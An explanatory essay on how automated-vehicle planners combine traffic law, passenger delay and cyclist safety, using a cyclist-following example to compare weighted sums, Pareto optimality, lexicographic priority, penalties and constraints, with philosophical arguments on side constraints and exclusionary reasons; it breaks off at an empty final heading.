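# Combining traffic law, passenger time and the safety of cyclists and pedestrians in one planning objective for automated vehicles

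## The conflict when an automated vehicle follows a cyclist

In an automated vehicle, software chooses and carries out the driving manoeuvres. The part that chooses, the planner, generates possible movements for the next few seconds and picks one, commonly by giving each movement a single number and ranking them. But different people want different things from the vehicle. Passengers want to arrive on time, cyclists and pedestrians (known as vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body to protect them) want room and safety, and legislators want traffic to keep to the rules. One proposal is to combine all these interests in the same number, with a weight for each party.

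Much of the time the proposal makes no difference, because the same manoeuvre suits everyone. Interests conflict in ordinary situations, such as when an automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with a speed limit of 30 km/h. The road is 7 m wide, with two equal lanes separated by a solid double line that vehicles may not cross. The oncoming lane is empty, and the passenger is late for a meeting.

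The road and the speeds come from a simulation in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025). This group at Delft University of Technology adapted them from a real incident in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road and a human driver overtook illegally. The late passenger comes from a scenario shown to experts in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), though the cyclist in that scenario rides at half the vehicle's speed.

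### Four options

The vehicle can stay behind the cyclist, or it can pass with a small, a medium or a large gap.

Following the cyclist keeps the vehicle on its own side of the line but slows it down. The vehicle covers 100 m in 12 seconds at 30 km/h and in 72 seconds at the cyclist's pace, so every 100 m of following adds a minute to the passenger's trip. Following can also affect the cyclist. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a car close behind for a long time raised cyclists' stress and their sense of risk. The effect presumably depends on the following distance, and a vehicle that drops well back spares the cyclist most of it.

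Passing close ends the delay and takes the vehicle only slightly over the lane line, but leaves the cyclist very little room. A medium gap is better for the cyclist but takes the vehicle further over the line, and a wide gap is best for the cyclist but takes it furthest over.

When a vehicle has to cross the centre line to pass a cyclist, leaving more clearance takes it further into the oncoming lane. Suppose the lane is 3.5 m wide, the cyclist takes up the outer 1.2 m and the vehicle is 1.8 m wide. That leaves half a metre for the gap between them. Any wider gap pushes the vehicle over the line by the difference, so a gap of 1.5 m puts it a metre into the oncoming lane. The law and the cyclist's safety therefore conflict, at least if the breach is measured by its size. Suryana and colleagues measure it that way, but they concede that a police officer may see a crossing as all or nothing.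 In that case, a vehicle that is going to cross the line anyway has no legal reason to leave the cyclist less room.

Some legal systems let drivers cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist. The United Kingdom is one, according to an expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed. The case considered here has no such exception.

### How a planner chooses

In outline, a planner generates a set of candidate trajectories, each a path with the speeds along it. It discards those that break a constraint, scores the rest, and sends the best one to be executed. Moments later it repeats the process with new information about the road.

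Real systems divide this work in various ways. In the planner that Suryana and colleagues used for their supervision framework, a search algorithm joins short, precomputed pieces of movement into a path to the goal that minimises a weighted sum of four terms, for length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles, and entry into areas that traffic rules close off. A controller then turns the path into acceleration and steering by solving a small optimisation problem at every time step, within limits on how hard the vehicle can accelerate, brake and turn.

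The objective is the single number that the planner minimises (a cost) or maximises (a score). A weight sets how much one term of the objective counts relative to another. A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet, however well it does on the objective. A soft constraint is a condition that the planner may break at a stated penalty.

A small sum shows how they differ. Let the cost of an option be

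cost = (line weight × line cost) + (delay weight × delay cost) + (cyclist weight × cyclist cost)

and give the four options the following costs, invented for the purpose:

| Option | Line | Delay | Cyclist | Total, all weights 1 | Total, line weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Pass close | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Pass with a medium gap | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Pass wide | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 18 |

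The road is the same in both columns. With equal weights, the vehicle passes the cyclist with a medium gap, but it stays behind when the weight on the line is doubled.

Treating the double line as a hard constraint rules out all three passes before scoring, so the vehicle follows the cyclist however long the line runs and however late the passenger gets. Under a soft constraint, a long enough delay can make the vehicle cross the line. Suppose the weights are equal again and every option that crosses the line carries a flat penalty of 20. The medium pass then costs 29 and following costs 11, so the vehicle still follows. But if the double line runs on for kilometres and the delay cost of following rises from 8 to 30, following costs 33 and the vehicle overtakes.

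On the road, it can be hard to tell a hard constraint from a soft constraint with a large penalty, since the vehicle behaves the same way until other considerations outweigh the penalty. For example, Suryana and colleagues explain that in normal driving the Delft planner treats forbidden parts of the road much like obstacles, by giving them a large weight. When a separate check finds that the vehicle's behaviour fits someone's priorities badly, that weight can fall temporarily, and the planner's search may then run through the oncoming lane. In their simulation, the vehicle reached its goal in 18 seconds when it used the oncoming lane, and in 35 seconds when it followed the cyclist.

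Not every system lays out its options for comparison. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and can recommend a manoeuvre in words, may not expose any intermediate options. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) therefore test such models from outside, by changing the prompt or the traffic scene and observing whether the decision changes. The cyclist's interests must still be balanced against the passenger's, but there is no explicit weight to inspect.

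### Whose reasons the vehicle should respond to

Path length and smoothness are engineering criteria, but the idea that a planner should answer to a list of affected people comes from a debate about weapons. Campaigners and governments had demanded that lethal autonomous weapons stay under "meaningful human control", so that humans, not computers, decide on the use of force and are responsible for it. Nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant until Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They intended it to cover self-driving cars as well.

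Their theory sets two necessary conditions. Under the tracing condition, the outcome of a system's operation must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use. The tracking condition, which is the one that matters for the planner, requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Here, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against a manoeuvre from somebody's point of view.

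Responsiveness here requires that the vehicle's behaviour would change if the reasons for it changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this notion of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. Suppose the vehicle stays behind the cyclist only because its software cannot judge the width of the gap. Its behaviour is lawful, but it isn't tracking the legislator's reason, because it would also stay back on a road with a dashed line. A vehicle that does track the reasons would pass if the line were dashed, and would hold back if a lorry came into view.

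Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, applied the tracking condition to cars that a human and a computer take turns driving. Work in this line sorts reasons by level. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) gives examples of moral (respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering) reasons. Some of these reasons belong to the person in the seat and others to people far from the road, so a policymaker's reasons can bear on an overtaking manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues call the relevant people stakeholders and, for the cyclist case, choose three: a policymaker who cares about compliance, a driver or passenger who cares about time, and a cyclist who cares about safety and comfort.

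The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state explicitly that the only built-in restriction is that the reasons be human. A vehicle can therefore satisfy the condition while ignoring its passenger, provided it responds sufficiently to designers or legislators, and it can do so while pursuing bad goals. The condition also does not require reasons to be scored. The Delft group went on to give each stakeholder a score and add the scores up, but ranking reasons is another way to make a vehicle responsive to them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a simple ranking rule from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, under which the system acts on a reason close to the immediate action only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. If the passenger's wish to overtake is the close reason and the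 legislator's ban is the distant one, the vehicle follows the cyclist to the end of the double line without using any weights.

### Why the dull case matters

Much of the writing on the ethics of automated vehicles concerns unavoidable crashes, in which the vehicle can only choose whom it hits and the reader has to say who should die. These cases are versions of the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several. They isolate a single moral distinction well, but they are a poor guide to following a cyclist, where nobody need be hurt, the outcomes are uncertain, and the stakes are minutes of delay, centimetres of clearance and a traffic offence. Deciding whom to sacrifice has no obvious bearing on how many minutes of delay would justify crossing the line by a metre.

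Safety benchmarks also don't settle what an automated vehicle should do behind a cyclist. Suryana and colleagues point to United Nations guidelines that compare automated vehicles with a "competent and careful" human driver in situations such as another car cutting in. Everyone benefits when the vehicle handles those situations well, but when it follows a cyclist, any choice leaves someone worse off than another choice would.

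The stronger argument is that a human driver who squeezes past a cyclist decides only for that occasion, while shared software applies the same choice across many vehicles. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that with shared software "algorithms become policy", so a small change in how vehicles approach a crosswalk applies at every crosswalk. He adds that caution alone doesn't solve the problem, because a car moving faster than walking pace cannot be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, and walking pace is too slow for people who need to get somewhere.

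Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that automated vehicles distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone designed them to, and that a heuristic such as "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the question of how to distribute it. Their subtitle refers to a continuous trolley problem, which suggests that the line between routine driving and crash dilemmas is less sharp than critics of the trolley problem claim. The wide pass supports this view, since it lowers the risk to the cyclist but slightly raises it for anyone who might come round the bend, beyond the range of the vehicle's sensors.

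### Three questions

Kozlovski breaks tracking into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them against each other, and acting on the result. According to Kozlovski, the main difficulty is deciding whose reasons count and what to do when they conflict. For a planner, this difficulty can be divided into three questions.

The invented table above assumed, without argument, that a minute of delay, a breach of law and a cyclist's fright can be measured on a common scale. Kozlovski doubts that such a scale always exists, and warns that designers who assign precise values to reasons may be making up a unit of measurement. If the reasons do not determine a best option, the planner's result reflects a choice by its designers that the calculation hides.

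One might hold that the passenger's meeting should never count against the cyclist's safety, however small its weight, or that the double line should be a constraint rather than a term in the sum. These claims concern the form of the objective, so adjusting the weights cannot fully express them.

In the table, doubling one weight was enough to keep the vehicle behind the cyclist. That weight could be set by an engineer at the manufacturer, a regulator, or a passenger who is running late and has a menu on the dashboard. In each case, the cyclist is affected by the choice but has no say in it.

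## What one weighted cost can and cannot represent

A weighted sum of costs cannot produce some sensible behaviours, however the weights are set. The reasons are mathematical and hold for any costs, regardless of whose interests they represent.

### Pareto-optimal options

Let each option x have n costs, f1(x) to fn(x), where lower is better. The weighted sum is

S(x) = w1·f1(x) + w2·f2(x) + … + wn·fn(x)

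and the planner picks the option with the smallest S. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal options together form the Pareto front.

Pareto optimality is a weak standard. All four options in the earlier table meet it, including the close pass that leaves the cyclist very little room, because that pass crosses the line by less than the other passes and takes less time than following. The standard excludes only options that could be improved on one measure without worsening another, such as a medium-gap pass that swings further over the line than it needs to.

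If every weight is positive, the plan with the lowest weighted sum S is Pareto-optimal. Suppose the planner picked x although y dominates it. Then y is no worse than x on any cost and better on at least one. Since every weight is positive, S(y) is smaller than S(x), so the planner would not have picked x. The proof fails if a weight is zero. With no weight on the cyclist's cost, two passes that differ only in how much room they leave the cyclist would tie, and the planner might pick the closer one.

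### An option that no weights choose

The converse is false, since some Pareto-optimal options never win. Suppose the road widens further on, and the vehicle has three options with these invented costs:

| Option | Risk | Delay | Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ | Largest weighted cost, weights ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow to the end | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for a wider stretch, then pass | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
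| Pass at once | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Waiting is Pareto-optimal, since following is worse on delay and passing at once is worse on risk, but it never has the lowest weighted sum. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice, as *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) sets out, so let the weight on risk be w and the weight on delay be 1 − w. The weighted sum is then 10(1 − w) for following, 10w for passing at once, and always 6 for waiting. The first two add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or less, which is lower than the 6 for waiting.

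On a graph of risk against delay, the straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0) passes through (5, 5), so waiting, at (6, 6), lies on the far side of it from the origin. Options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, so minimising the sum never selects a point where the front curves inward, away from the origin. Points that some weights can select are called supported. If waiting were at (4, 4), it would be supported and would have the lowest sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

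The missing middle option is a real loss only if what happens in each encounter matters in its own right. A vehicle that follows in half of such encounters and passes at once in the other half averages (5, 5), which beats (6, 6) on both costs, so there is no reason to want the middle option if only the averages matter. However, half of the cyclists would then face a risk of 10.

Dents in the Pareto front are common in motion planning. A weighted sum is certain to reach the whole front only when the costs are convex, which roughly means that a blend of two trajectories never costs more than the same blend of their costs. Driving around obstacles breaks this condition. For example, if one trajectory stays behind a cyclist and another swings out and passes, the trajectory halfway between them hits the cyclist.

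Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, measured how much a weighted sum misses. For each of several planning problems, they drew 200 random sets of weights and counted the distinct trajectories found by minimising the weighted sum of the costs, then by minimising the largest weighted cost. With two obstacles between start and goal, the sum gave 9 trajectories and the maximum gave 17. On a network of 1,000 points, the counts were 11 and 40. The counts were 22 and 29 for a simulated automated car sharing a three-lane road with a human driver, with costs for heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other car. The relative gap was smallest for driving, but the sum's trajectories there were variations on a few types of manoeuvre.

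### Minimising the largest weighted cost

The alternative that Wilde and colleagues tested scores each option by its worst weighted cost:

M(x) = the largest of w1·f1(x), …, wn·fn(x)

At equal weights, this selects waiting in the example (last column of the table), as it does for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. In general, every Pareto-optimal option is selected under some weights.

Because M ignores everything except the worst term, it can't distinguish (6, 6) from (6, 0) at equal weights, though the second is plainly better. Wilde and colleagues break such ties by adding a very small multiple of the plain sum. A bigger drawback is computation time. A planner that searches a network of road positions for the lowest sum can keep just the route with the lowest sum so far to each position. With a maximum, it can't discard the other routes, because a partial route that looks worse now may turn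 out better once the remaining costs are added. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. In tests on a network of 2,000 points, storing up to 50 partial routes per point gave nearly optimal results but took about 250 times as long as an ordinary search. Using an estimate of the remaining cost brought the factor below 35. With that estimate, storing five routes per point gave close to optimal results in almost no extra time.

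The maximum still returns a single option for each setting of the weights. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes a planner that uses one search tree to keep every trajectory that no other dominates, and so approximates the whole Pareto front. A person or a further rule must then choose a trajectory from that front.

### Why small changes of weight cause jumps

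In the example, a risk weight of 0.49 makes the vehicle pass at once, because passing has a weighted cost of 4.9 and following has one of 5.1. At 0.51, the vehicle follows to the end. Raising the weight by 0.02 therefore moves the risk from 10 to 0 and the delay from 0 to 10, with no intermediate outcome.

Bachtler (2026) proves in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that the weights under which any given option is best form a convex region, and that neighbouring regions touch only along shared borders, where the options tie. Changing the weights therefore affects the manoeuvre only when they cross a border, and the vehicle then switches to a different manoeuvre. In the earlier table of four options, with the other two weights held at 1, the vehicle passes wide while the line weight is below about 0.67, passes with a medium gap up to 1.4, and follows above 1.4.

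The direction of a jump is predictable. For two costs, *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves that giving one cost more of the total weight never makes that cost higher in the chosen option. The size of the jump depends on which options the road offers, so it cannot be predicted from the weights alone. An engineer who raises the line weight from 1.1 to 1.3 and sees no change may conclude that the setting hardly matters, when raising it by another 0.1 would stop the vehicle overtaking. Close to a border between two manoeuvres, the vehicle can also switch back and forth while the weights stay fixed, because small errors in the planner's cost estimates vary from one planning cycle to the next.

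### Units and measures as hidden weights

Measuring delay in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every delay cost by 60, which has exactly the effect of multiplying the delay weight by 60. So "equal weights" is not a neutral setting until somebody has justified the units. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this point about penalties in machine learning: a coefficient has no meaning on its own, and one that works for one problem may fail on another whose costs have a different scale. Dividing each cost by a typical or maximum value removes the units, but the choice of divisor is then the hidden weight. (Doing this between people raises a further problem, about comparing their interests at all.)

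Changing a cost's unit multiplies all its values by the same factor, but changing what the cost measures can reorder the options in ways that a new weight cannot. In the earlier table, the close, medium and wide passes cost 3, 5 and 8 for crossing the line. Suppose instead that crossing is all or nothing, as a police officer may treat it, and costs 5 however far the vehicle goes. With the same equal weights, the total cost is 14 for the close pass, 9 for the medium pass, 7 for the wide pass and 11 for following. The lowest-cost option changes from the medium pass to the wide one, which gives the cyclist more room.

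Squaring the costs can allow a weighted sum to choose waiting for the wider stretch, which no weights could select before. Waiting then has costs of 36 and 36, while each of the other two options has one cost of 100 and one of 0. With equal weights of a half, waiting scores 36 and the others score 50 each. Squaring makes one large cost count for more than two moderate ones, and higher powers bring the result closer to that of the weighted maximum. The limits of a weighted sum therefore depend on how the designer measures the terms, and a designer who squares the risk is judging how bad large risks are compared with small ones.

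### Lexicographic priority

Under a lexicographic priority, a lower concern decides only between options that tie on every higher one, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. In the four-option table, the vehicle follows if the line comes first and passes wide if the cyclist comes first. If delay comes first, the three passes tie at 1 and the next concern decides between them.

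Weights can reproduce a strict priority order over a finite list of options. The simplest case is a set of yes-or-no violations. If endangering the cyclist has a weight of 4, breaking the law 2 and delaying the passenger 1, the two lower violations add up to 3 and can never outweigh the highest one. Doubling the weight at each rank works for any number of ranks, because each power of two exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) treats such criteria as the digits of a binary number, so the total preserves their ranking. Ten rules need a top weight of only 512, and the same weights work in every traffic situation.

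Graded violations are harder to represent because the weights needed depend on how small the differences in risk are. Suppose reducing risk always takes priority over reducing delay, and the vehicle can either follow, with no risk and a delay of 10, or pass, with a risk of 0.1 and no delay. For the weighted cost to favor following, the weight on risk must be more than 100 times the weight on delay. If passing has a risk of 0.001 instead, the ratio must exceed 10,000. Any finite list of options has a smallest nonzero difference in risk, so some ratio is large enough for that list. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) describes the usual method for linear problems, which uses successive powers of a large number N as weights, and notes that the weights in earlier results depend on the particular problem.

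When risk can take any value in a range, there is no smallest difference in risk, so no factor is large enough for every pair of options. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function, weighted sum or not, can reproduce a lexicographic order over a continuum.

To prove this, suppose a function U gave every pair of risk and delay a number, with lower numbers for better pairs. At any risk level r, a delay of 0 is better than a delay of 1, so there is a gap between U(r, 0) and U(r, 1). Every pair with a lower risk is better than every pair with a higher risk, so the gaps for different risk levels cannot overlap. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the risk levels between 0 and 10 cannot, so there cannot be a different fraction for each risk level, and U cannot exist.

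A lexicographic order on the plane has no numerical representation because every level of the higher concern would need its own interval of the number line. Textbooks often say instead that a plane has too many points to fit on a line, but Mandler shows that some orderings rank every two points of the plane strictly and still have a numerical representation. He also proves that a numerical representation always exists if each criterion sorts the options into finitely many classes. A planner that rounds risk into a hundred bands can therefore express a strict priority in one number, provided its designers accept that risks within a band count as equal.

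There are two ways to keep the continuum. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) shows that a sum as simple as risk + ε·delay represents the order if ε may be an infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Ordinary optimisation software doesn't handle such numbers. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) uses real weights but shrinks those on lower-ranked rules towards zero during the search. The sum eventually ranks any two options correctly, but in general no fixed set of weights does so for all pairs.

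In principle, a big enough weight exists for any real machine despite the theorem, because a computer stores only finitely many numbers. But Penlington and colleagues point out that very unequal weights make the optimisation numerically unstable, and engineers therefore settle for moderate ones, which let some violations through. If risk counts 1,000 times as much as delay, the planner will accept an extra 0.01 of risk to save more than 10 units of delay. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in their own controller in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. The controller's penalties differ by orders of magnitude from tier to tier, but a large enough gain on a lower tier can still outweigh a violation on a higher one.

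### The price of a constraint

A constraint seems to avoid weighting altogether, but in well-behaved problems each constraint has a weight that gives the same result. Suppose the vehicle can choose any risk r from 0 to 10, for instance by being more or less patient about when to pass, and that

delay = (10 − r)²/10

If the risk r may not exceed 4, the shortest delay is 3.6, at r = 4. Lowering the limit to 3 raises the delay to 4.9. At r = 4, the delay rises at a rate of 1.2 per unit of risk removed. This rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

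If the planner instead minimises delay + 1.2·r without the constraint, the total is 8.4 at r = 4 and 8.5 at both 3 and 5, so it again chooses 4. Ramirez and colleagues prove that a weighted cost gives the same choice as a constraint for convex problems generally, provided the weight equals the constraint's multiplier.

Finding that weight is difficult, because the planner must usually solve the constrained problem first. In the example, a weight of 1 gives a risk of 5, which exceeds the limit, and a weight of 2 reduces the risk to 0 but adds unnecessary delay. Ramirez and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or below, and the other six raised it to 75 percent or more. They acknowledge that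 a finer search might have found a suitable weight. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried.

Penalising only the part of the risk above the limit is easier. Minimising delay + c·(excess over 4) gives r = 4 for every c of 1.2 or more, so the designer only has to set the weight high enough. This is called an exact penalty. Wu and Braatz (2024) state the condition for predictive controllers, which choose a movement by optimising over the next few seconds. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the violations, its weight must exceed the largest multiplier.

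The penalty has to be proportional to the excess. If it grows with the square of the excess, the planner chooses r = 4 + 6/(1 + 10c), which is about 4.55 for c = 1 and 4.06 for c = 10, and which stays above 4 however large c is. A squared penalty is so small near the limit that a slight violation always lowers the total cost. Hajieghrary and colleagues nevertheless chose squared penalties because their solver ran more reliably with them.

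Even a proportional penalty can enforce a limit on risk exactly only if the delay saved per unit of extra risk is finite at that limit. Suppose the delay is 10 − √(10r), where r is the risk, and the limit on risk is zero. The delay saved per unit of risk then grows without bound as r approaches zero, so a penalty with weight W still allows a risk of 2.5/W², which is above zero however large W is.

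### Where the equivalence fails

In the three-option example, a limit of 6 on risk makes the vehicle wait for the wider stretch, because waiting has the shortest delay of the options that remain. Weighting risk instead of limiting it cannot produce this choice, whatever the weight. Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth version of this failure, in which the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1, for x between 0 and a quarter turn. Adding a weighted sin x to the cost puts the minimum at sin x = 1, which breaks the limit, if the weight is under 1, and at sin x = 0 if it is over 1. The right answer lies between these, and even a weight equal to the limit's Lagrange multiplier doesn't produce it. In the three-option example, penalising only the risk above 6 makes the vehicle wait if the penalty is more than 1.5 per unit.

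Sometimes no option meets every constraint. Suppose a second cyclist rides out of a driveway beside the moving vehicle, too late for it to drop back. On the road described earlier, a gap of 1.5 m would put the vehicle a metre over the line, so it can't both keep that gap and stay in its lane. With hard constraints, the planner has no permitted trajectory. With penalties, it still has a best one. The weights made no difference while both limits could be met, but now they affect which trajectory is best. Suppose the weight on missing gap is three times the weight on crossing the line. If the penalties are proportional, the vehicle goes the whole metre over the line and keeps the full gap. If they are squared, it goes 0.75 m over the line and passes 0.25 m closer to the cyclist.

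The penalty needed to enforce a constraint also changes with the situation. In the earlier soft-constraint example, every pass carried a flat penalty on top of its total in the four-option table. With equal weights, the lowest-cost pass totals 9 plus the penalty. Following totals 11 when its delay cost is 8, so any penalty above 2 keeps the vehicle behind the cyclist. When the delay cost is 30, following totals 33 and the penalty must exceed 24. A longer double line means a longer delay, so the penalty needed grows with the length of the line, and one tuned in a village may fail on a mountain road. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) study exact penalties for controllers of this kind, where the constraints depend on the situation.

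A very high penalty for crossing the line would stop the vehicle from crossing to avoid a delay on any road. But the penalty must also be low enough that the vehicle crosses when that is the only way to avoid hitting a cyclist, and perhaps also to avoid lesser harms. If the objective weights the longest delay that should not justify a crossing more heavily than the smallest harm that should, no fixed penalty works for both cases.

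## Whether a reason should be a constraint or a cost

Moral and legal philosophers have ways to prevent a long delay from justifying a crossing while still allowing one in an emergency. Some engineers have built controllers on related ideas.

### Side constraints

The best-known defence of moral constraints is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick held that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. He rejected what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", in which a person aims for as few rights violations as possible, whoever commits them.

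The two views give different answers when one violation would prevent several. Suppose that by passing a cyclist too closely, the vehicle could get in front of a reckless driver and keep him from doing the same to two other cyclists further on. A planner that minimises the number of close passes would pass the cyclist, because this results in one close pass instead of two. A planner that treats close passing as a side constraint would stay back. Nozick defends such constraints on the ground that people lead separate lives. The frightened cyclist gains nothing from the protection of the other two, and there is no larger being that both bears the harm and receives the benefit.

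A cost can imitate such a constraint. The philosopher James Dreier argued in 1993 that any moral view can be restated as an instruction to maximise something, provided the agent's own acts count as part of the outcome. In this example, the planner would give its own close passes more than twice the weight of anyone else's. If the reckless driver threatened ten cyclists, the planner would have to give its own more than ten times the weight, so a constraint that holds in every case needs an infinite weight. Nozick had considered infinite weights in a footnote and called such restatements "gimmicky".

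Some views cannot be restated in this way. Campbell Brown pointed out in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that a view on which every available option is wrong cannot be a maximising view, because some option in a finite list always ranks highest. When a view can be restated, the restatement keeps its verdicts but loses the reasons for them. One designer may keep the vehicle behind the line because the law requires it, and another because crossing there is usually dangerous. Their planners could have the same costs on every road they have tested. On a new road, where the sensors show half a kilometre of empty lane, the designers would disagree about whether the vehicle may cross, and the costs would not settle the question.

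### Rules that exclude reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described how a rule can defeat a consideration without outweighing it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he defined an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons. One of his examples is a soldier whose commander orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend urges the soldier to disobey. The soldier admits that the friend may have a good case, but he thinks the order means it is no longer his place to weigh it.

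Exclusionary reasons have a scope, so a rule can exclude some considerations and leave others in play. Suppose the ban on crossing the double line excludes the passenger's delay but nobody's safety. The planner can apply this by charging every option that crosses the line the same delay as following, so that time saved by crossing never counts in its favour. With the costs from the earlier four-option table and all weights at 1, the result is:

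| Option | Line | Delay as counted | Cyclist | Total | Total if following is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 28 |
| Pass close | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 | 19 |
| Pass with a medium gap | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Pass wide | 8 | 8 | 1 | 17 | 17 |

Following now beats the medium pass by 5, and would still do so if the delay were 30 or 300. In the last column, a lorry close behind could push the vehicle into the cyclist, which raises the cyclist cost of following from 3 to 20. The vehicle then crosses the line, so this method avoids the problem with fixed penalties.

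Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives a reason to ignore even a consideration that everyone agrees is real. It holds that an authority's directive binds people who would act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they followed it than if they judged for themselves. The engineers who painted the double line had presumably surveyed the bend, while a driver sees only what is visible at that moment. Drivers who reconsidered the line each time they wanted to cross it would lose the benefit of the survey.

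Raz also thought that authority varies with what people know, so an expert pharmacologist may not need to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. A manufacturer could claim the same exemption for a vehicle whose sensors detect things further away than a driver can see. This argument has some force on a straight road, but it is weaker where other people rely on the line, such as a rider waiting to turn out of a farm track who expects nothing to come from that side.

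### Sanctions and prices

If the planning objective treats the fine for crossing a double line as an ordinary cost, the vehicle can cross whenever its passenger is in enough of a hurry. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price from a sanction. People pay a price to do something permitted, such as using a toll road, whereas a sanction is a detriment that the law attaches to something forbidden.

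Prices and sanctions give the cost different shapes. Under a price, the cost can rise smoothly from zero, so a passenger's slight delay can justify moving ten centimetres into the oncoming lane. Under a sanction, the cost jumps at the boundary. According to a summary of Cooter's article by Living Economics, a teaching website, this jump reinforces people's tendency to obey, which makes setting the right standard more important than setting the right penalty. The summary recommends prices where the costs of complying differ greatly from person to person.

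Cooter advises lawmakers to price an activity when they can measure the harm it does but don't know how much of it each person should do. They should instead set a standard, backed by sanctions, when they can identify the right behaviour but not the harm from each departure. The double line looks like the second case. Highway engineers can say that vehicles should keep out of the oncoming lane on a blind bend, but hardly anyone could quantify the expected harm from crossing the line by half a metre at a particular time of day.

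Passengers differ in how much a delay matters to them, which favours treating a fine as a price. But a planner that did so would also have to multiply the fine by the chance of being caught. A fine of €200 with a 1 percent chance of detection comes to €2 per crossing, and less on roads without police. Such a planner also wouldn't be copying most human drivers. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of two books on why people obey the law, Rasmusen (2015) remarks that nobody believes penalties explain all compliance, and doubts that they are even the typical motive.

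### Where constraints need costs

Rules can produce bad results when a machine applies them literally. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a vehicle that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human. The vehicle might fail to brake before a crash because braking would give its occupants whiplash. Treating harm as a cost avoids this mistake, because the vehicle can weigh the whiplash against the crash. A cost can also reflect how far a vehicle crosses a line on the road and for how long.

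Constraints can also conflict, as in the earlier example of a second cyclist riding out of a driveway, and someone then has to decide which breach is worse.

Deontological moral views hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Threshold deontology, the usual compromise, holds that a constraint binds until keeping it would cause enough harm, after which the consequences decide. Nozick left open whether his side constraints give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who defends thresholds, accepts that constraints do give way. Larry Alexander objected that any threshold is arbitrary, because if a constraint yields to save a thousand lives but not 999, a single life decides whether the act is permitted. Moore compares this to asking how many stones make a heap, and thinks a boundary can exist even if it is vague.

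That reply is less useful to an engineer, because a planner needs an exact threshold, not a vague term like "a heap". The earlier flat penalty for crossing the line was a threshold of this kind, and a long enough delay outweighed it. Most threshold deontologists have disasters in mind, not long delays. A designer who agrees with them must choose both where the threshold lies and which costs can count towards it.

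### Absolute constraints under risk

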